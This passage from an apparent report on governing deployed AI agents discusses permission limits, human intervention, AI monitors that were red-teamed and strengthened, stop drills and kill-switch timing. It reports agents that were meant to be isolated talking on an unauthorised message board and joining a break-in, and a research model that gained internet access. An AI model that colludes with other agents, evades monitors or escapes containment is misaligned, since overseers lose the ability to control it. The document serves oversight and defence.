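The sorting is sensible, but an outsider who tricked the agent into granting access could copy files before anyone withdrew that access, so some of the 60 per cent classed as "reversible" may not be fully so. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year on software licences but gives no error rates. Its case shows that a company can sort its agent's work by risk, but not how much harm this prevents.

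### Limiting what agents can do

Others would rather make dangerous actions impossible than rely on tired reviewers to spot them. IMDA also recommends limiting an agent to the tools and data its task needs, and preventing users from giving it more authority than they have themselves. It prefers access controls to written instructions because an agent may ignore an instruction not to use a tool.

By default, the drug company MSD allows agents that arrive inside software it buys to work only within their supplier's own product, since the supplier may never have tested what they do across several companies' systems. At OCBC's private bank, agents draft reports on where customers' wealth came from, but they can't start work by themselves or decide whether to accept a customer.

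A permission limit works as well on the ten-thousandth action as on the first, but someone has to configure each new capability. It also doesn't prevent an agent from misusing the permissions it has. The insurer can stop its agent from paying more than £5,000, but an agent that is allowed to refuse claims can refuse valid ones.

### Stepping in when something goes wrong

Anthropic argues that people don't need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters. Its study of Claude Code found that experienced users work roughly this way. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

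Anthropic reads this as a move to active monitoring. That is plausible, but users who don't approve actions beforehand will need to interrupt more often anyway. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Counting interruptions doesn't show whether people stopped the harmful actions.

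People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures may be too low, because Anthropic couldn't see any review that customers carried out afterwards.

People also have to notice a mistake before they can step in. A programmer sees an error message when the agent breaks something, but a wrongful refusal looks the same as a correct one until someone reads the file.

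### Using AI to watch AI

Supporters of AI monitors say that only a machine can read all the output of 20,000 actions a day. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted. Apollo Research then attacked the check, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the share of missed attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

The insurer would still need to know the rate of false alarms. Suppose its agents attempt ten dangerous actions and about 20,000 harmless ones a day, and a monitor blocks 89 per cent of the dangerous actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day, the monitor would miss about one dangerous action and block about 200 harmless ones, which would take a person nearly 17 hours to review at five minutes each. Reviewers who see more than 20 false alarms for every real one may soon begin to approve blocked actions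 without checking them.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For the claims agent, limiting permissions first makes sense, because nobody has to approve or monitor an action it can't take. A monitor can then check the routine steps, and reviewers can spend their time on refusals.

### Different controls for one agent and for two hundred

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, argue that companies apply one kind of control to four different problems. They match each problem to an older field that has dealt with something like it:

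| Scale | Field | Typical failure | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Control theory, which steers machines by feedback | The agent drifts from its task | Fixed limits on steps and spending |
| Agents that share files and tools | The study of complex systems | One agent's mistake spreads to others | Automatic cut-offs between groups of agents |
| People supervising agents | Cybernetics, the study of regulation | Approval becomes a ceremony | Approval only for high-consequence acts |
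| The whole fleet | Software operations | Quality declines slowly and nobody notices | Less autonomy once errors exceed an allowance |

Errors that spread are a good reason to look beyond the single agent. If each error directly causes k further errors on average, and k is below 1, one mistake leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) errors in total, counting itself. The total is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or above, errors can keep spreading until something stops them. Testing the claims agent alone can't measure k, because k depends on what other agents do with its output. The number of pairs of agents that might affect each other also grows quickly, from 45 with ten agents to 19,900 with 200.

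Telukunta and colleagues base their approach to human supervision on the Law of Requisite Variety, a principle from the 1950s. It holds that people can control a system only if they have as many responses as it has ways to go wrong. They express this as an inequality: human capacity multiplied by the help people get from tools must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. There is no agreed way to measure that variety, but hours of work give a rough idea. Two reviewers have 16 hours a day for 167 hours of approvals, so tools that sort and summarise requests would have to cut the work more than tenfold. If a company makes agents easier to launch without also improving these tools, it will end up with more agents than its supervisors can oversee.

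Their error allowance is probably the most useful idea for a deployer. If the insurer accepts mistakes in 0.5 per cent of its 20,000 daily decisions, its allowance is 100 mistakes a day. While errors stay well below that limit, the agents keep their current autonomy. As errors approach it, the insurer sends more decisions to people. Autonomy then depends on recent results rather than an old memo, though the insurer has to keep sampling decisions to estimate its error rate.

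Telukunta and colleagues tested the framework on 62 documented failures of AI agents. They traced 84 per cent mainly to the individual agent, but 82 per cent involved more than one of the four scales. The 82 per cent figure supports the framework less than it seems to, because almost any failure also involves someone not noticing the problem or a missing operational safeguard. AI models classified the failures, and the first author settled disagreements.

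The researchers also scored 35 companies' deployments, and all 35 landed in the lowest maturity band. They used only public evidence and counted anything undisclosed as absent, so the scores reflect companies' disclosures more than their practices. None of the companies had published evidence of controls on groups of agents, and because the index gives most weight to the weakest area, that one gap kept every score low. None of the 22 software tools in the study fully covered groups of agents either, which makes it more likely that the companies actually lack these controls.

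### OpenAI's agents and the 35-second stop

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a better argument for controls on groups of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Even a careful review of any one agent beforehand would have revealed little about how 1,200 would act together.

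OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI therefore relied mostly on limits and automation rather than more human approval.

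Monitoring also has to cover the right agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal monitoring did not cover reinforcement-learning runs when outside researchers began testing it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company now monitors all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

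If the insurer's 20,000 actions were spread evenly over the day, its agents would take about eight in 35 seconds and more than 400 in half an hour. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and with a sample of 200 claims a week, the insurer would typically need four weeks to notice that the claims agent's error rate had doubled. A faster switch would make almost no difference to a fault of that kind, so the insurer should spend its money on detecting such faults sooner.

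### Who could stop an agent, and how fast

Few organisations seem to know how quickly they could halt an AI system. In February 2026 ISACA polled 681 European professionals in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy. 59 per cent didn't know how quickly their organisation could do so after a security incident, and 21 per cent said within half an hour (ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system*). Some respondents, such as privacy officers, may never have needed to find out, so their answers don't show that their organisations would be slow. It would still be a bad sign if the staff on duty during an incident didn't know.

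Leaders in the EY and Oxford Economics survey were far more confident than ISACA's respondents, with 65 per cent saying they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. They hold more senior posts and answered a different question ten months later. Neither survey tested respondents' answers, and senior people may assume that a shutdown control exists because they approved the budget for one.

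Only 42 per cent of ISACA's respondents were confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 11 per cent were completely confident. Yet 40 per cent said that people approved most AI-generated actions beforehand. This suggests that an organisation can require approval for most AI actions and still be unsure that it could investigate an incident.

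### Evidence a deployer should hold

A policy that promises human oversight is weak evidence for the same reason as any other policy. The insurer's board could ask for these records instead:

| Record | What it should contain | A quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every agent, with its own identity and a named owner | Compare it with the accounts that are active in company systems |
| Permissions | What each agent can read, change, spend and send | Try a forbidden action and see whether the system blocks it |
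| Logs | Each action, with the agent's version, its inputs and any approval | Have someone outside the team explain one refusal from the logs alone |
| Approvals | How long reviewers took and how often they said no | Plant known errors, including late in a shift |
| Stop drills | Times for noticing, deciding and stopping | Run one without warning |

IMDA recommends a central catalogue of agents' identities and permissions, partly so that a company can find and remove agents it no longer needs. The drill will also miss any agent that isn't in the catalogue.

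Telukunta and colleagues suggest quarterly drills with written timings. A useful drill for the claims agent might go like this:

1. On an ordinary evening, an organiser plants a harmless but obvious fault, such as a run of refusals on invented claims, and starts a clock.
2. The organiser notes when somebody notices, when a person with the authority to do so orders a stop, and when the last action takes place.
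3. The team counts what went out after the order, including payments already in the queue and work by any other agents that the claims agent had started.
4. Handlers decide claims by hand until the agent is back.

Organisations will be tempted to skip the last step. If the insurer had to stop its agent for eleven days, as OpenAI did with its training, handlers would have to process nearly 1,500 claims, which would take more than 700 hours. A director who knows that the company can't manage this will hesitate to order a stop, even if the switch works well.

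Four successful drills a year prove little about reliability because, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, they are consistent with a switch that fails about half the time. The insurer could test the switch alone every week, on one agent at a quiet hour, and run the full drill each quarter. A year of weekly successes would rule out a failure rate above about 6 per cent.

### Testing whether oversight keeps pace

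Oversight that works well today might not work with twice as many agents. The insurer could test this by randomly assigning its reviewers to queues of 50 or 150 consequential actions a day. It would plant errors at the same rate in both queues until each group had seen about 130 planted errors, which would give roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 92 to 80 per cent. It should also record how many of the real errors that reviewers caught were stopped before they affected any customer.

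If the catch rate held up on the longer queues, the insurer could let its agents do more without hiring more reviewers. If the rate fell, the insurer would first have to hire reviewers or take permissions away from the agents. It should repeat the test after any big change in the agents' work, because reviewers who can handle 150 burst-pipe claims a day may not manage 50 claims for gradual damp.
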